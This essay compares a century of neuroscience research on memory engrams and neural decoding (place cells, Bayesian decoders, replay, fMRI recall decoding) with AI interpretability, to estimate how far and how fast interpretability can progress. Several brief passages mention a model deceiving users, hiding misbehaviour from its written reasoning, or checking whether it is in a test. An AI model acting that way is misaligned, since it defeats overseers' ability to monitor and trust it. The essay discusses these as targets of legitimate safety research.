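# What decades of neural decoding of memory suggest about interpretability timelines

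## Two attempts to read a network from the inside

Neuroscientists who study memory and researchers who study AI models face much the same task. Both look inside a network of many simple, connected units to find out what it has learned and how. Memory researchers have been doing this for more than a century. Interpretability, the study of what a trained AI model's internal states and parameters represent and compute, took its present form only in the 2010s. The search for memory in the brain is an obvious precedent, and one of few, for judging how long interpretability will take and how far it can get.

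### The brain and the search for memory

A neuron is a cell that sends out brief electrical pulses, and it "fires" when it sends one. A synapse is the junction at which one neuron makes another more or less likely to fire. In the knee-jerk reflex, a tap below the kneecap stretches the thigh muscle, which makes a sensory neuron fire. Through a single synapse in the spinal cord, that neuron triggers a motor neuron that contracts the muscle. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons and perhaps 100 trillion synapses, and nobody can explain what most of them do nearly as clearly.

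Much of the work on memory concerns the hippocampus, a curved structure deep in each half of the brain. In 1953 a surgeon removed much of Henry Molaison's hippocampus on both sides to treat his epilepsy, and afterwards Molaison could form almost no new lasting memories of events. The hippocampus also contains place cells, neurons that fire mainly when an animal is in one part of its surroundings, such as the north-east corner of a box. If two of a rat's place cells respond to overlapping areas and both fire, the rat is probably in the overlap, which neither cell alone would reveal. This is a small example of a population code, in which many neurons jointly carry information that no single one carries alone. An experimenter who records enough place cells can estimate where the rat is without looking at it. Neuroscientists use the word decoding for predicting what a brain represents from its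 measured activity, and AI researchers use it the same way for models.

Place cells show where a rat is now, but a memory has to last while nothing is recalling it, so it needs a durable physical form. *Memory engrams* (Josselyn and Tonegawa, 2020) traces the modern search for that form to the German zoologist Richard Semon, who in 1904 coined the word "engram" for the "enduring though primarily latent modifications" that a stimulus leaves behind. The word now means the lasting physical change in a brain that stores a particular memory. For example, if a mouse gets a shock in a certain box and later freezes when it is put back there, the engram is whatever changed in its brain to store the memory of the shock. Semon would not guess at the mechanism because he thought that, with the knowledge of his day, it was "a hopeless undertaking".

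The American psychologist Karl Lashley tried it anyway. He trained rats on mazes, cut out pieces of cortex (the brain's outer sheet) of various sizes from various places, and tested what the rats remembered. Their memory depended on the size of the cut, not its location. According to *Fifty years since Lashley's In search of the Engram* (2001), he concluded in 1950, after 33 years of this work, that memories are spread out within functional areas of the cortex and that a memory trace is not an isolated connection from an input to an output. The encyclopedia entry *Lashley, Karl (1890-1958)* reprints a passage in which he admitted to sometimes feeling that "the necessary conclusion is that learning is just not possible", though he added that learning does sometimes occur. Cutting out tissue was a poor way to find memories, because if a memory is stored in scattered cells, a small cut removes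 only a few of them.

Lashley's student Donald Hebb had by then proposed what to look for. In 1949 he suggested that when one neuron repeatedly helps to fire another, some growth or chemical change makes it better at doing so. Neurons that are active together would thus bind into a "cell assembly". Activity in part of the assembly could revive the whole, and losing a few cells need not destroy it, which fits Lashley's results with rats rather well. *The Hebb Synapse Before Hebb* (Brown, Bligh and Garden, 2021) quotes Hebb calling the general idea "an old one" and describes an earlier synaptic theory by William McDougall, which McDougall's contemporaries ignored.

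Direct tests on cells had to wait for better tools. From 2009 on, as Josselyn and Tonegawa recount, researchers could kill the few neurons that held a mouse's fear of a tone, after which the mouse largely stopped freezing at the tone. They could also tag the neurons that were active while a mouse received a shock, and later make it freeze in a harmless box by shining light on those neurons. Josselyn and Tonegawa both led such experiments and call the evidence for engrams compelling, but they list the exact physical basis of a specific experience among the things still to discover. *Engrams reconsidered* (O'Sullivan, 2025), a thesis written inside an experimental memory laboratory at Trinity College Dublin, says more bluntly that "we remember, and yet no memory has ever been found". The two positions are closer than they sound, because the experimenters know which memory the light revives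 only from having arranged the shock and tagged the cells while it happened. Nobody has worked out from the cells alone that they stand for that shock.

### The model and its numbers

A language model takes in text and computes the probability of each possible next word or piece of a word. Its weights are its stored parameters, and a large model has hundreds of billions of them. An automatic procedure adjusts them slightly, over an enormous number of examples, in whatever direction improves the predictions, so no engineer chooses their individual values. Its activations are the numbers it computes while processing an input. If a model processes "The capital of France is" and then "The capital of Italy is", its weights stay the same but its activations change. Roughly, weights correspond to the strengths of synapses and activations to the firing of neurons.

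A model neuron is a small piece of arithmetic. It multiplies each input *x* by a weight *w*, adds up the results together with one more stored number *b*, and passes the sum through a simple function *f*:

*a* = *f*(*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ + *b*)

The result *a* is the neuron's activation. Take a neuron with two inputs, weights of 0.5 and −3, *b* equal to zero, and an *f* that turns negative numbers into zero. Inputs of 2 and 1 give 1 − 3 = −2, so the activation is 0. Inputs of 2 and 0 give an activation of 1. We know exactly how this neuron computes its output, but we can't tell what it is for without knowing what its two inputs stand for. Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, call neural networks black boxes in this sense, because researchers know every parameter and operation but cannot tell by inspection what knowledge the parameters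 encode.

Interpretability researchers usually look first for features. A feature is a property of the input or of the model's reasoning that a neuron or a direction in activation space represents. Chris Olah, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, gives a single-neuron example in *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021): neuron 447 in one layer of InceptionV1, an image-recognition network, detects cars. If the activations of a whole layer are treated as the coordinates of a point, a direction is a fixed pattern of increases and decreases across many neurons at once. Such a pattern can represent a feature that has no neuron of its own. In 2024 Anthropic's researchers found such a pattern for the Golden Gate Bridge in their model Claude.

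### Five levels of understanding

To say that someone "understands" a network can mean at least five things. In rough order of difficulty:

1. Locating. Researchers find which parts of the network matter for something. In mice, Mark Mayford's group tagged the neurons that were active during fear training and found, in one part of the amygdala, that more of them were active again at a later test than chance would produce. In a language model, finding the pattern for the Golden Gate Bridge is an achievement of this kind.

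2. Decoding from activity. Researchers predict what the network represents at a given moment from measurements of its activity. The rat's position from its place cells is the standard case in brains. In a language model, researchers can train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a labelled property from activations. Given the activations for "The cat meows for dinner", a probe might report that "cat" is a noun and "meows" a verb. A more recent tool is the Jacobian lens, which reads out concepts that a model represents partway through its computation. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a version that more reliably brings up the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning.

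3. Changing by intervention. Researchers silence, stimulate, replace or edit a component and get the change in behaviour that they expected. Light on tagged neurons makes the mouse freeze. When Anthropic turned up the bridge pattern in Claude, the model steered every conversation back to the Golden Gate Bridge.

4. Reading content from structure alone. Researchers look only at the connections, with nothing running, and say what the network has learned. For a brain this would mean taking preserved tissue and stating what the animal remembered; no method does that for an arbitrary memory. A wiring map by itself is not enough even for simpler questions. The roundworm *C. elegans* has a tiny nervous system and a full map of it exists, yet the map did not suffice to explain how the worm behaves, as He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024), in *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks*,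 point out. For a language model, the equivalent would be to open the file of weights and list the facts it stores without ever running the model. Olah holds that a patient researcher can read algorithms directly off a network's weights, though his examples come largely from image networks.

5. An account complete enough to rule things out. Researchers show that something is absent. For a brain, they might show that no trace of a traumatic memory remains anywhere after treatment. Behaviour cannot settle that: Josselyn and Tonegawa describe "silent" engrams in amnesic mice, memories that no natural cue could bring back but that direct stimulation of the cells could. For a language model, they might show that no input whatever would lead it to deceive its users.

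The fifth level concerns everything the network could do, while the others require only a well-chosen part. *Trading places*, an essay in the neuroscience magazine The Transmitter, cites a result that, in the worst case, the number of interventions needed to fully understand a network's circuits grows exponentially with the number of neurons. Silencing every possible subset of 50 neurons would take 2⁵⁰ experiments, about a million billion. Real networks may need far fewer interventions than the worst case, but success at decoding or steering does not guarantee success at the fifth level.

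He and colleagues recommend another set of levels to AI researchers, from the vision scientist David Marr. Marr separated what a system computes, what procedure it follows, and what physical parts carry the procedure out. For example, a cash register adds, and it may do so in decimal or binary, using cogs or silicon. Unlike the five levels above, which sort answers by how much they let someone do, Marr's levels sort questions. He and colleagues observe that interpretability research has so far concentrated on the question about physical parts and left the question of what is being computed, and why, relatively unexplored.

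Because "understanding" has several levels, there is no single date by which interpretability will succeed. People have different levels in mind, and some have several. *The Case for Radical Optimism about Interpretability* counts a system as interpretable when people can grasp in the abstract which algorithms it runs, and also when they can change its internal states with useful and predictable effects. These could arrive decades apart. The leading laboratories have also changed which level they aim for. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Anthropic's team long worked towards a full understanding of a model's mechanisms, and now favours research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as inspecting activations to catch misbehaviour that a model's written reasoning does not reveal. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar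 change a year earlier, moving away from what Smith (2025), in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, written with Neel Nanda and six others, calls "ambitious reverse-engineering". These changes are retreats from the fifth level, but by the standards of the second and third they are what one would expect of people whose tools work well enough to use.

Memory research shows the same split. The first deliberate erasure of an engram came 105 years after Semon coined the word. No one has read a memory from structure, which is probably what a layperson would mean by finding one.

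### Neuroscience as a reference class

A reference class is a set of past cases used to set a starting expectation for a new one. A family planning a new kitchen will get a better estimate by asking how long their neighbours' kitchens took than by adding up the builder's schedule, and they may then lower the estimate because their own kitchen is smaller. Applied to interpretability, the argument is that a trained model, like a brain, is a large network that learning has shaped and nobody designed in detail, so the pace at which neuroscientists reached each level of understanding is a reasonable first guess for models. Known differences between brains and models then raise or lower that guess.

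*The limited upside of interpretability*, an essay posted on the forum LessWrong in November 2022, makes nearly this argument. It calls biological systems, as studied in neuroscience and evolutionary biology, "plausibly the best reference class" for large deep-learning models. On the third step, it concedes that researchers have far easier access to a model's internals than to a brain's, but predicts only a moderate speed-up from this because of computational irreducibility. An astronomer can calculate where the Earth will be in a million years without waiting for the planets to move, but some systems allow no such shortcut, and the only way to learn what they will do is to let them run. If an advanced AI model in its environment is such a system, even perfect access to its internals would not yield a quick forecast of its behaviour.

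One reader replied that this proves less than it seems to. Nobody can predict the individual moves of AlphaZero, the game-playing program, without running it, but anyone who knows roughly how it works can predict that it will win. It may likewise be easy to determine whether a model is checking if it is still in a test environment, even if predicting its every action is not. The reply seems right about the first three levels, where irreducibility matters little. It is weaker at the fifth, since a single well-founded prediction about AlphaZero is much less than a guarantee about every situation it might meet. The essay's first two steps also hold without the third. Someone could accept neuroscience as the starting point and still believe that access changes nearly everything.

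Some people would reject the comparison because they think the two fields differ too much for one to tell us anything about the other. Neuroscientists record from a small fraction of an animal's neurons and lose the animal at the end, whereas the advantages Olah lists for studying artificial networks include complete recordings, known weights and the freedom to intervene. On this view, memory research was slow mostly because it had to wait for instruments, so people who already have the instruments can ignore its history. O’Sullivan argues that existing concepts of computation and information processing do not apply to living systems. If so, the comparison could also fail because neuroscientists may have been stuck on a difficulty that models, which are literally computers, do not have. A reference class with one main member is also a weak basis for any forecast. *The limited upside of interpretability*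 itself mentions gene editing as a more hopeful case, since scientists there have learned through long trial and error to make some predictions from the genetic code alone.

Many neuroscientists make the comparison nonetheless. He et al., a group drawn from both fields, describe a joint "grand challenge" of explaining how distributed mechanisms give rise to complex behaviour. According to the gloomier essay in The Transmitter, researchers face the same obstacles in explaining artificial networks as in explaining brains, and an intervention can lead them to credit a group of neurons with a function it doesn't perform. At Cosyne, a large computational neuroscience conference held in Lisbon in 2026, Olah asked the audience for help, arguing in part that models are easier to study than brains, so people who cannot work out a model probably cannot work out a brain either. The neuroscientist who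 reported on the talk in *What's going on in computational neuroscience nowadays?* (2026) thought he was right on the technical points but had misjudged the audience, many of whom care about animals and brains for their own sake. The neuroscientist also noted that artificial networks differ from brains in some fundamental ways.

Most of this disagreement is about how much of the century since Semon was spent getting measurements and how much was spent interpreting them. If nearly all of it was spent on measurement, full access to a model removes the main obstacle, and we can infer little about interpretability timelines from the history of neuroscience. Recent neuroscience provides a partial test, because its instruments have improved so quickly. Ba (2025) writes in *Mechanistic Interpretability* that the past decade brought major advances in recording brain activity, at both larger and finer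 scales, and that a theory linking neural computation to intelligent behaviour "remains elusive". This is weak evidence against the idea that only better instruments were missing, because even the best of those recordings cover far less of a brain than a researcher can see of a model.

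## Decoding memories from recorded brain activity

Memory research has better quantitative results for decoding from activity than for any of the other four levels of understanding. Most of these results come from rats, where researchers can decode an animal's position from its place cells to within a few centimetres. Recordings from people are much coarser, but people can report what they are remembering, so an experimenter can try to decode an actual recollection.

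### From single place cells to a position

O'Keefe and Dostrovsky (1971) described the first place cells in *The hippocampus as a spatial map*. They recorded single cells in 23 rats, using up to eight movable electrodes mounted on each rat's skull, while the rats walked, ate, groomed or slept on a platform of 24 by 36 centimetres. They also presented clicks, whistles, smells, moving lights and touch. Of the 76 cells they recorded, eight fired only, or most, when the rat was in one part of the platform and facing a particular way.

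The evidence was thin, and O'Keefe and Dostrovsky called it preliminary. The clearest of the eight cells fired only when the rat faced certain directions while an experimenter's hand held it by the shoulders, and it stopped responding when the lights went out. Another 31 of the 76 cells responded inconsistently or to nothing the experimenters tried. The researchers nevertheless proposed that the hippocampus supplies the rest of the brain with a map. They could not identify the cues that tied the cells' firing to the rat's location. Turning the platform, switching off fans and covering parts of the view mostly made no difference, so they suspected that each cell relied on several cues and could still respond when any one of them was missing.

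It is hard to infer a rat's position from a single place cell. The cell fires irregularly and is silent in most of the box, so when it is silent, the rat could be almost anywhere. In larger spaces, the rat's position can be ambiguous even when the cell fires. Park, Dvorak and Fenton (2011), in *Ensemble Place Codes in Hippocampus*, recorded place cells in a 1.8 by 1.4 metre box and found that one cell could have several separate firing areas.

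Decoding therefore wasn't possible until researchers could record many cells at once. In 1993 Matthew Wilson and Bruce McNaughton recorded between 73 and 148 cells simultaneously in each of three rats as they searched a box for chocolate pellets. They first measured each cell's average firing rate in each part of the box. Then they compared the firing in a one-second window with the averages for every place and chose the best match. After they subtracted the tracking equipment's error, their estimates were off by about 5 centimetres in two rats and 2 in the third. They calculated that an accuracy of 1 centimetre would require about 130 cells with a one-second window and about 380 with a window of a tenth of a second.

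Wilson and McNaughton also removed a partition and let the rats into an unfamiliar half of the box. At first, the cells' activity predicted position there poorly. In one rat, 17 cells had a clear spatial pattern in the new half during the first ten minutes and 27 during the next ten, and the decoding error fell accordingly. The pattern for the familiar half stayed much the same. The researchers were in effect watching a new spatial memory form, although they could not see which synapses had changed to produce it.

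### Calculating the probability of each place

Picking the best match gives one answer and no measure of how sure to be of it. Zhang, Ginzburg and colleagues (1998), in *Interpreting Neuronal Population Activity by Reconstruction*, instead calculated a probability for every place. They started from Bayes' rule, the standard formula for reasoning backwards from an observation to its cause. Let *x* be a place and *n* the list of spike counts, that is, how many times each cell fired in a window of *T* seconds. Then

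*P*(*x* | *n*) = *P*(*n* | *x*) × *P*(*x*) / *P*(*n*)

The left-hand side is the probability that the rat is at *x*, given the spikes. *P*(*x*) is the share of time the rat spends at *x*, which a camera can measure. *P*(*n*) is the same for every place, so it only scales the result. The remaining term, *P*(*n* | *x*), is the probability of those spikes if the rat is at *x*.

Two assumptions supply it. One is that each cell *i* fires at random around an average rate *f*ᵢ(*x*) that depends on the place, so that its spike count follows a Poisson distribution:

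*P*(*n*ᵢ | *x*) = (*T* *f*ᵢ(*x*))^*n*ᵢ × exp(−*T* *f*ᵢ(*x*)) / *n*ᵢ!

The other is that, at any given place, the cells fire independently of one another, so their probabilities multiply. Multiplying them and dropping everything that does not depend on *x* gives the decoder:

*P*(*x* | *n*) ∝ *P*(*x*) × ∏ᵢ *f*ᵢ(*x*)^*n*ᵢ × exp(−*T* Σᵢ *f*ᵢ(*x*))

Here ∝ means "is proportional to", ∏ multiplies over all the cells, and Σ adds over them. The product is large for places where the cells that fired usually fire fast. The exponential is small for places where the cells as a group usually fire a lot, which corrects for the many spikes expected there.

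Suppose there are only two places and two cells. Cell 1 fires at 10 spikes per second in place A and 2 in place B, while cell 2 fires at 1 in A and 8 in B. In a quarter of a second, cell 1 fires twice and cell 2 once. If the rat spends equal time in both places, the scores are

A: 10² × 1 × exp(−0.25 × 11) = 100 × 0.0639 = 6.39

B: 2² × 8 × exp(−0.25 × 10) = 32 × 0.0821 = 2.63

The probability of A is 6.39 / (6.39 + 2.63), or about 0.71. If the rat instead spends three-quarters of its time in B, the probability of A given the same three spikes falls to 0.45, so B becomes the better guess.

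Neither assumption is quite true. Zhang and colleagues found that real place cells fire in bursts more often than a Poisson process would, and that cells with overlapping areas are not fully independent. The decoder still worked well. With 25 cells from a rat running on a figure-of-eight track, its average error was about 19 centimetres, compared with about 26 for a version of Wilson and McNaughton's matching. The error fell to about 7 centimetres when the researchers added the constraint that a rat cannot jump far between one moment and the next. Much of the accuracy therefore came from a fact the researchers supplied about how rats move, not from the neurons.

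Wilson and McNaughton's decoding came twenty-two years after the discovery of the first place cells. Bayes' rule and the Poisson distribution were both well over a century old by then, so a lack of mathematics can hardly explain the delay. Researchers lacked equipment that could record dozens of cells at once. For this level of understanding, the history supports the view that instruments were the main limit on memory research. AI researchers can record every activation in a model from the start.

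### Replay during sleep and rest

The decoder made its worst errors when the rat stood still, with the estimated position suddenly jumping to another part of the track. Zhang and colleagues attributed many of these jumps to the cells firing less then, which leaves little to decode, but thought that others might reflect real activity as the rat looked around or planned its next move.

In *Reactivation of hippocampal ensemble memories during sleep* (1994), Wilson and McNaughton recorded place cells in three rats during a task and during the sleep before and after it. Cells that fired together when the rat was in a particular location tended to fire together more in the sleep after the task than in the sleep before. Cells that fired in separate locations showed no such increase. The effect faded gradually over each sleep session.

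That result concerns which cells fire together, but later recordings also found patterns in the order in which they fire. In 2006 David Foster and Wilson reported that when awake rats paused at the end of a run, the place cells that had fired during the run fired again in reverse order. Neuroscientists call such repetitions replay.

Replay is the closest that animal experiments come to decoding a memory rather than a current position, because the rat is no longer on the route its cells represent. Decoded replay is harder to check than decoded position, because a camera records where a running rat is, but nothing independent shows which route a sleeping rat's brain is representing. Recordings of sleep before the task are therefore essential, because they show how often the same cells would fire together without the experience.

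Researchers have looked for replay in people too. *Replay in the human visual cortex during brief task pauses* (2025) trained a classifier to tell from brain scans which of six images a person was responding to. The classifier was right 63 per cent of the time, against 17 per cent by chance. The researchers then used similar classifiers to look for the same patterns during short breaks in the task, and linked the replay they found to what people had unconsciously learned about the order of the images.

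### Scanning people while they remember

Most experiments on people use functional MRI, which measures changes in blood oxygen as a stand-in for neural activity in small cubes of the brain called voxels. In the finest scans described here, a voxel is 1.5 millimetres across and holds many thousands of neurons, so the scans can't show individual place cells.

Position can still be decoded. Hassabis, Chu and colleagues scanned people as they moved around a virtual room (*Decoding Neuronal Ensembles in the Human Hippocampus*, 2009). When a participant reached a corner, the view tilted down to a patch of carpet that looked the same in all four corners, so the classifier could not rely on what the person was seeing. It could still distinguish the corners using activity in the hippocampus, in each of four participants.

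The same laboratory then tried to decode memories of events. For *Decoding Individual Episodic Memory Traces in the Human Hippocampus* (2010), Chadwick, Hassabis and colleagues showed ten people three seven-second film clips, each of a woman doing something ordinary, such as finishing a coffee and throwing away the cup. Participants watched each clip 15 times and practised recalling it. In the scanner they closed their eyes and recalled one clip at a time, 51 times in all. The researchers trained a classifier on all the recalls but one, used it to predict which clip was being recalled in the remaining one, and repeated this for every recall.

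HealthDay's *Mind Reading Moves Closer to Reality* reports an accuracy of about 45 per cent, compared with 33 per cent by chance. Over 51 recalls, that is about 23 correct guesses instead of 17. This is good evidence that the hippocampus carries some information about which clip a person is recalling, but decoding at this accuracy would be a very unreliable way to identify the clip.

It also leaves open what the classifier detected. In *Decoding information in the human hippocampus*, Chadwick, Bonnici and Maguire (2012) acknowledge that the clips differed in the woman, the actions and the setting. Any of these differences might have been enough. A follow-up experiment, reported in *Decoding overlapping memories in the medial temporal lobes using high-resolution fMRI*, narrowed the possibilities. Chadwick, Hassabis and Maguire (2011) used green-screen filming to make four clips that shared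 most of their content, and could still tell the memories apart in the hippocampus, though not in neighbouring regions. The method also works for people's own memories, not just rehearsed film clips. In *Two years later*, a 2018 experiment, classifiers distinguished above chance between three of a person's memories from two weeks earlier, and between three from ten years earlier.

All these experiments decode a memory while someone is recalling it. Police and courts would also like to know whether a person has seen a face or a place before, regardless of what that person says. Rissman, Greely and Wagner (2010), in *Detecting individual memories through the neural decoding of memory states*, mention that courts had already admitted evidence from recordings of electrical brain activity, first in America in 2001 and later in an Indian murder trial.

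The researchers tested the idea with functional MRI. Sixteen people studied a set of faces. About an hour later, they saw 400 faces in the scanner, some studied and some new, and said for each whether they recognised it and how confidently. Their answers let the researchers separate whether a person had seen a face from whether the person felt that they had, which usually go together. The researchers scored the classifier by how often it would correctly sort a pair of trials, one of each kind, so a score of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

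| What the classifier had to tell apart | Score |
|---|---|
| Studied faces that people called old, from studied faces that they called new | 0.75 |
| New faces that people called old, from new faces that they called new | 0.70 |
| Studied from new faces, when people called both old with low confidence | 0.59 |
| Studied from new faces, when people called both new with low confidence | 0.51 |

The scans showed fairly well whether people felt they recognised a face, but barely showed whether they had really seen it before. In a second experiment, seven people judged whether each face was male or female, without trying to recognise it. Their scans gave a score of 0.56 for telling studied faces from new ones, which is close to guessing.

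The bottom two rows are a hard test because people made too few confident mistakes to analyse, leaving only the faces they were least sure about. The result is still a problem for anyone hoping to use a scanner to find an engram. The classifier mostly detects the experience of recognising something. It may be unable to detect a stored memory that isn't affecting that experience, so a negative result does not show that the memory is absent. Rissman and Murphy (2024), who review later work on memory detection, add that people may deliberately try to defeat the test. They see promise in newer methods that decode memory from single trials, including memory for details of an event.

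### Putting a recollection into words

In the experiments so far, a classifier chooses from a short list. *Mind captioning* (Horikawa, 2025), the most ambitious recent attempt to decode recalled content, produces a sentence. Horikawa scanned six people while they watched short videos and again while they recalled some of them. Other people had written captions for the videos, and a language model turned each caption into a long list of numbers that captures its meaning. Horikawa trained a simple linear decoder to predict those numbers from brain activity. To turn the predicted numbers back into words, his program started with a meaningless placeholder. A second language model suggested changes, and the program kept the versions whose numbers were closest to those decoded from the brain, repeating these two steps 100 times.

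When people watched videos that the decoder had not been trained on, the resulting text picked out the right video from 100 candidates about half the time. Particle.news' *Mind-Captioning Study Turns fMRI Signals Into Coherent Text Descriptions* reports that accuracy for recalled videos reached nearly 40 per cent for the best participants. Chance is 1 per cent, so this is far beyond what Chadwick and colleagues could do with three clips in 2010. Some of the improvement comes from Horikawa averaging five scans of each test item.

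The language models could have written a plausible sentence around a few decoded words. A brain signal for "bird" and "snake" might become "a bird eats a snake" because that reads well. Horikawa tested for this by shuffling the words of the finished descriptions. The shuffled versions matched the decoded numbers less well, which suggests that the brain activity held some information about who was doing what to whom. When he trained the decoder on captions with scrambled word order, the program produced scrambled text, so the language model was not turning every input into a sensible sentence. These checks are persuasive about sentence structure, but they don't show that the words themselves are reliable, and half of the viewed videos were still matched to the wrong caption.

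Reconstructing the pictures is harder still. *Bridging Brain and Semantics* (2026) calls reconstructing video from functional MRI an open challenge even when the person is watching it, and notes that existing methods produce videos with the wrong objects.

### A code that changes from day to day

A decoder depends on cells continuing to behave as they did during its training. This long seemed a safe assumption. *Hippocampal Remapping and Its Entorhinal Origin*, a 2018 review, gives the standard view that a place cell's firing area usually stays in the same location as long as the surroundings do not change.

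In 2013 Yaniv Ziv and colleagues used a miniature microscope to follow large numbers of hippocampal cells over several weeks in mice that kept returning to the same track. On any two days, only about 15 to 25 per cent of the cells that represented the track were the same, even though the track had not changed and the mice had not forgotten it. Neuroscientists call this gradual turnover representational drift.

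Position could still be decoded because the cells that recurred kept their old firing areas. If a map has 1,000 cells and 20 per cent of them recur a week later, 200 are left. Wilson and McNaughton needed only about 130 to locate a rat to within a centimetre. The comparison is loose because the species and recording methods differ, but it shows how a large population can lose most of its cells and still have enough left to decode position.

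Relationships between cells may also be more stable than the activity of individual cells. In *A manifold neural population code for space in hippocampal coactivity dynamics*, Levy, Carrillo-Segura and colleagues (2023) imaged the hippocampus of mice in two environments over three weeks. Which cells tended to be active together generally changed less than where each cell fired. If the brain relies on these relationships, a list of where each cell fires describes the code at the wrong level, even if it accurately predicts the mouse's position on the day of recording.

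AI researchers have an advantage here because a model's weights normally stay fixed after release. The same input produces the same activations next month, so a decoder trained on them keeps working. A problem similar to drift arises when a company replaces the model with a newly trained one, because the features may then lie along different directions and researchers have to find them again.

### Present is not the same as used

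When a decoder beats chance on data it was not trained on, the recorded activity must contain information about the thing decoded, but the brain may not use that information. Similarly, a listener can tell roughly how hot the water in a kettle is from its sound, but the sound plays no part in switching the kettle off.

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives examples from both fields. Researchers can decode what kind of object a person is looking at from many parts of the visual system, but only some of those parts predict how the person will categorise it. Language models can likewise encode grammatical properties that their task does not require, and the accuracy of a probe for a property is a poor guide to how much the model's behaviour depends on that property. Full access to activations does not remove this problem and may make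 it worse, because the more activity researchers can record, the more they can decode that has no role in the behaviour.

The place-cell decoder has the same limitation. Zhang and colleagues showed that a simple neural network could carry out every decoding method they compared, so a rat's brain could in principle read its own place cells this way. Testing whether it does requires experiments that change the cells' activity, such as stimulating them and watching where the animal goes.

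A decoder can also choose only among the alternatives its designers gave it. Suppose the rat with two cells also visits a place C, where cell 1 fires at 10 spikes per second and cell 2 at 4. If the rat spends equal time in all three places, the same three spikes now make C the most likely location, with a probability of 0.57, compared with 0.30 for A and 0.12 for B. A decoder built without C would still put the rat in A with a probability of 0.71, and its output would not show that a place was missing. Similarly, the classifier for three film clips would assign one of the three to a person who was thinking about none of them.

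Horikawa's method loosens this restriction because it can produce sentences that nobody wrote in advance. But its decoder was trained only to predict the meaning of captions, which describe what is visible in a video. If someone recalling a clip also remembered that the room had been cold, or that the woman looked like an aunt, the method could not detect this unless a caption could have included it.

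## Single cells or populations: the search for the unit of the code

A decoder can find a rat's position from whatever the recordings contain, even if no one knows whether the meaningful unit is the single place cell or the whole population. Researchers who want to explain the network have to choose a unit. If each neuron stands for something, they can study neurons one at a time and compile a dictionary. That dictionary would mislead them if meaning lies only in patterns across many neurons, in which case they must find the right patterns first. Neuroscientists have argued about this for more than fifty years. Interpretability researchers started with single neurons and had largely abandoned them by 2023, but some returned to them in 2026.

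### From fly detectors to concept cells

The British physiologist Horace Barlow made the best-known case for the single cell. In 1953 he found cells in the frog's retina that responded to a small, fly-like spot moving nearby. In *Single units and sensation* (1972), he generalised from such findings and proposed that what we perceive at any moment corresponds to a few active cells out of a very large number, each standing for something about as complex as the meaning of a word. He also proposed that the faster such a cell fires, the more likely it is that the thing it stands for is present. Barlow thought a whole scene, such as a dog chasing a ball, would activate several of these cells rather than a single one at the top, so he compared them to cardinals rather than to a pope.

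An experimenter who accepts this should record a cell, find out what makes it fire, and name the cell after that. In 2005, Rodrigo Quian Quiroga and colleagues seemed to have done this in people. They recorded from eight epilepsy patients who had electrodes implanted to locate the source of their seizures, and showed each patient around 90 pictures. One cell in the hippocampus responded to photographs of the actress Jennifer Aniston on her own, and to almost nothing else. Another responded to photographs of Halle Berry, a drawing of her, pictures of her masked as Catwoman, and her written name. Since a written name looks nothing like a face, the cell was responding to the person rather than to any arrangement of shapes.

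Neuroscientists now call these neurons concept cells. As Bau Lab's *Neuron Interpretation* recounts, the finding inspired AI researchers to look for similar neurons in image networks. In 2021 they reported one that responded to photographs and drawings of Spider-Man and to the word "spider".

But ninety pictures are a small sample of what a person knows, and a cell that responds to one of them probably responds to many things that weren't shown. Quian Quiroga's group later estimated that a typical cell in this part of the brain responds to between 50 and 150 of the 10,000 to 30,000 things an adult can recognise. The next day, the Aniston cell also responded to Lisa Kudrow, Aniston's co-star in *Friends*. Barlow was right that few cells fire at once and that a person can often name what makes a cell fire, but the name covers only the things the experimenter happened to test.

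### Codes that no single cell carries

The case for populations got its standard example from the motor cortex, which helps to control movement. In 1986 Apostolos Georgopoulos, Andrew Schwartz and Ronald Kettner recorded cells there while monkeys reached in various directions. Each cell had a preferred direction, for which it fired fastest, but it also responded to many others. If θ is the angle between the movement and the cell's preferred direction, its firing rate *d* was roughly

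*d* = *b* + *k* cos θ

where *b* is the cell's average rate and *k* measures how strongly it is tuned. The cosine changes slowly near its peak, so a single cell is a poor guide to direction. The researchers therefore drew an arrow for each cell, *C*ᵢ, pointing in its preferred direction. They multiplied each arrow by how far the cell's rate rose above or fell below average during a movement *M*, and added up the results:

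*P*(*M*) = Σᵢ (*d*ᵢ(*M*) − *b*ᵢ) *C*ᵢ

The sum *P*, which they called the population vector, pointed close to where the arm was going.

Suppose four cells prefer east, north, west and south, with *b* = 20 and *k* = 10, and the arm moves 30 degrees north of east. The rates are 28.7, 25, 11.3 and 15, which differ from the average by 8.7, 5, −8.7 and −5. A negative arrow to the west counts as a positive one to the east, so the arrows add up to 17.3 east and 10 north. Their sum points exactly 30 degrees north of east, a direction that none of the four cells prefers.

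The formula does not prove that the cells represent direction. Emanuel Todorov argued in 2000 that cells that only controlled muscles would show many of the same patterns, since moving an arm in a given direction uses particular muscles. Neuroscientists kept disputing what the motor cortex encodes long after they could decode movements from it well enough to steer a robotic arm.

Each cell in Georgopoulos's experiment had a preference that someone could name, but Mattia Rigotti and colleagues (2013) showed that decoding doesn't require this. They analysed more than 200 cells in the prefrontal cortex of monkeys that saw two objects in a row and then had to either recognise or reproduce the sequence. Many of the cells responded to combinations, such as a particular object in a particular task, a property called mixed selectivity. The researchers altered the data so that no cell's average activity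 differed between the two tasks, and they could still decode the task from the population.

A toy case shows how this can happen. Cell 1 fires for a flower and never for a car, in either task. Cell 2 fires for a flower in the recognition task and for a car in the reproduction task. Averaged over the objects, each cell fires equally in the two tasks, so an experimenter testing them one by one would conclude that neither is related to the task. But if both fire, the task must be recognition, and if only cell 1 fires, it must be reproduction. Rigotti and colleagues also found that the population's activity became less varied on trials where the monkeys made mistakes, which suggests that the mixtures help the monkeys do the task.

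If populations carry the code, a few patterns of joint activity could still account for nearly all of it. Carsen Stringer and colleagues (2019) tested this in the visual cortex of mice. They recorded about 10,000 cells at once while the mice saw 2,800 photographs, and showed each photograph twice to separate responses to the picture from random variation. They then ranked the patterns by how much of the response each accounted for. The *n*th pattern's share fell as a power law, roughly in proportion to 1/*n*.

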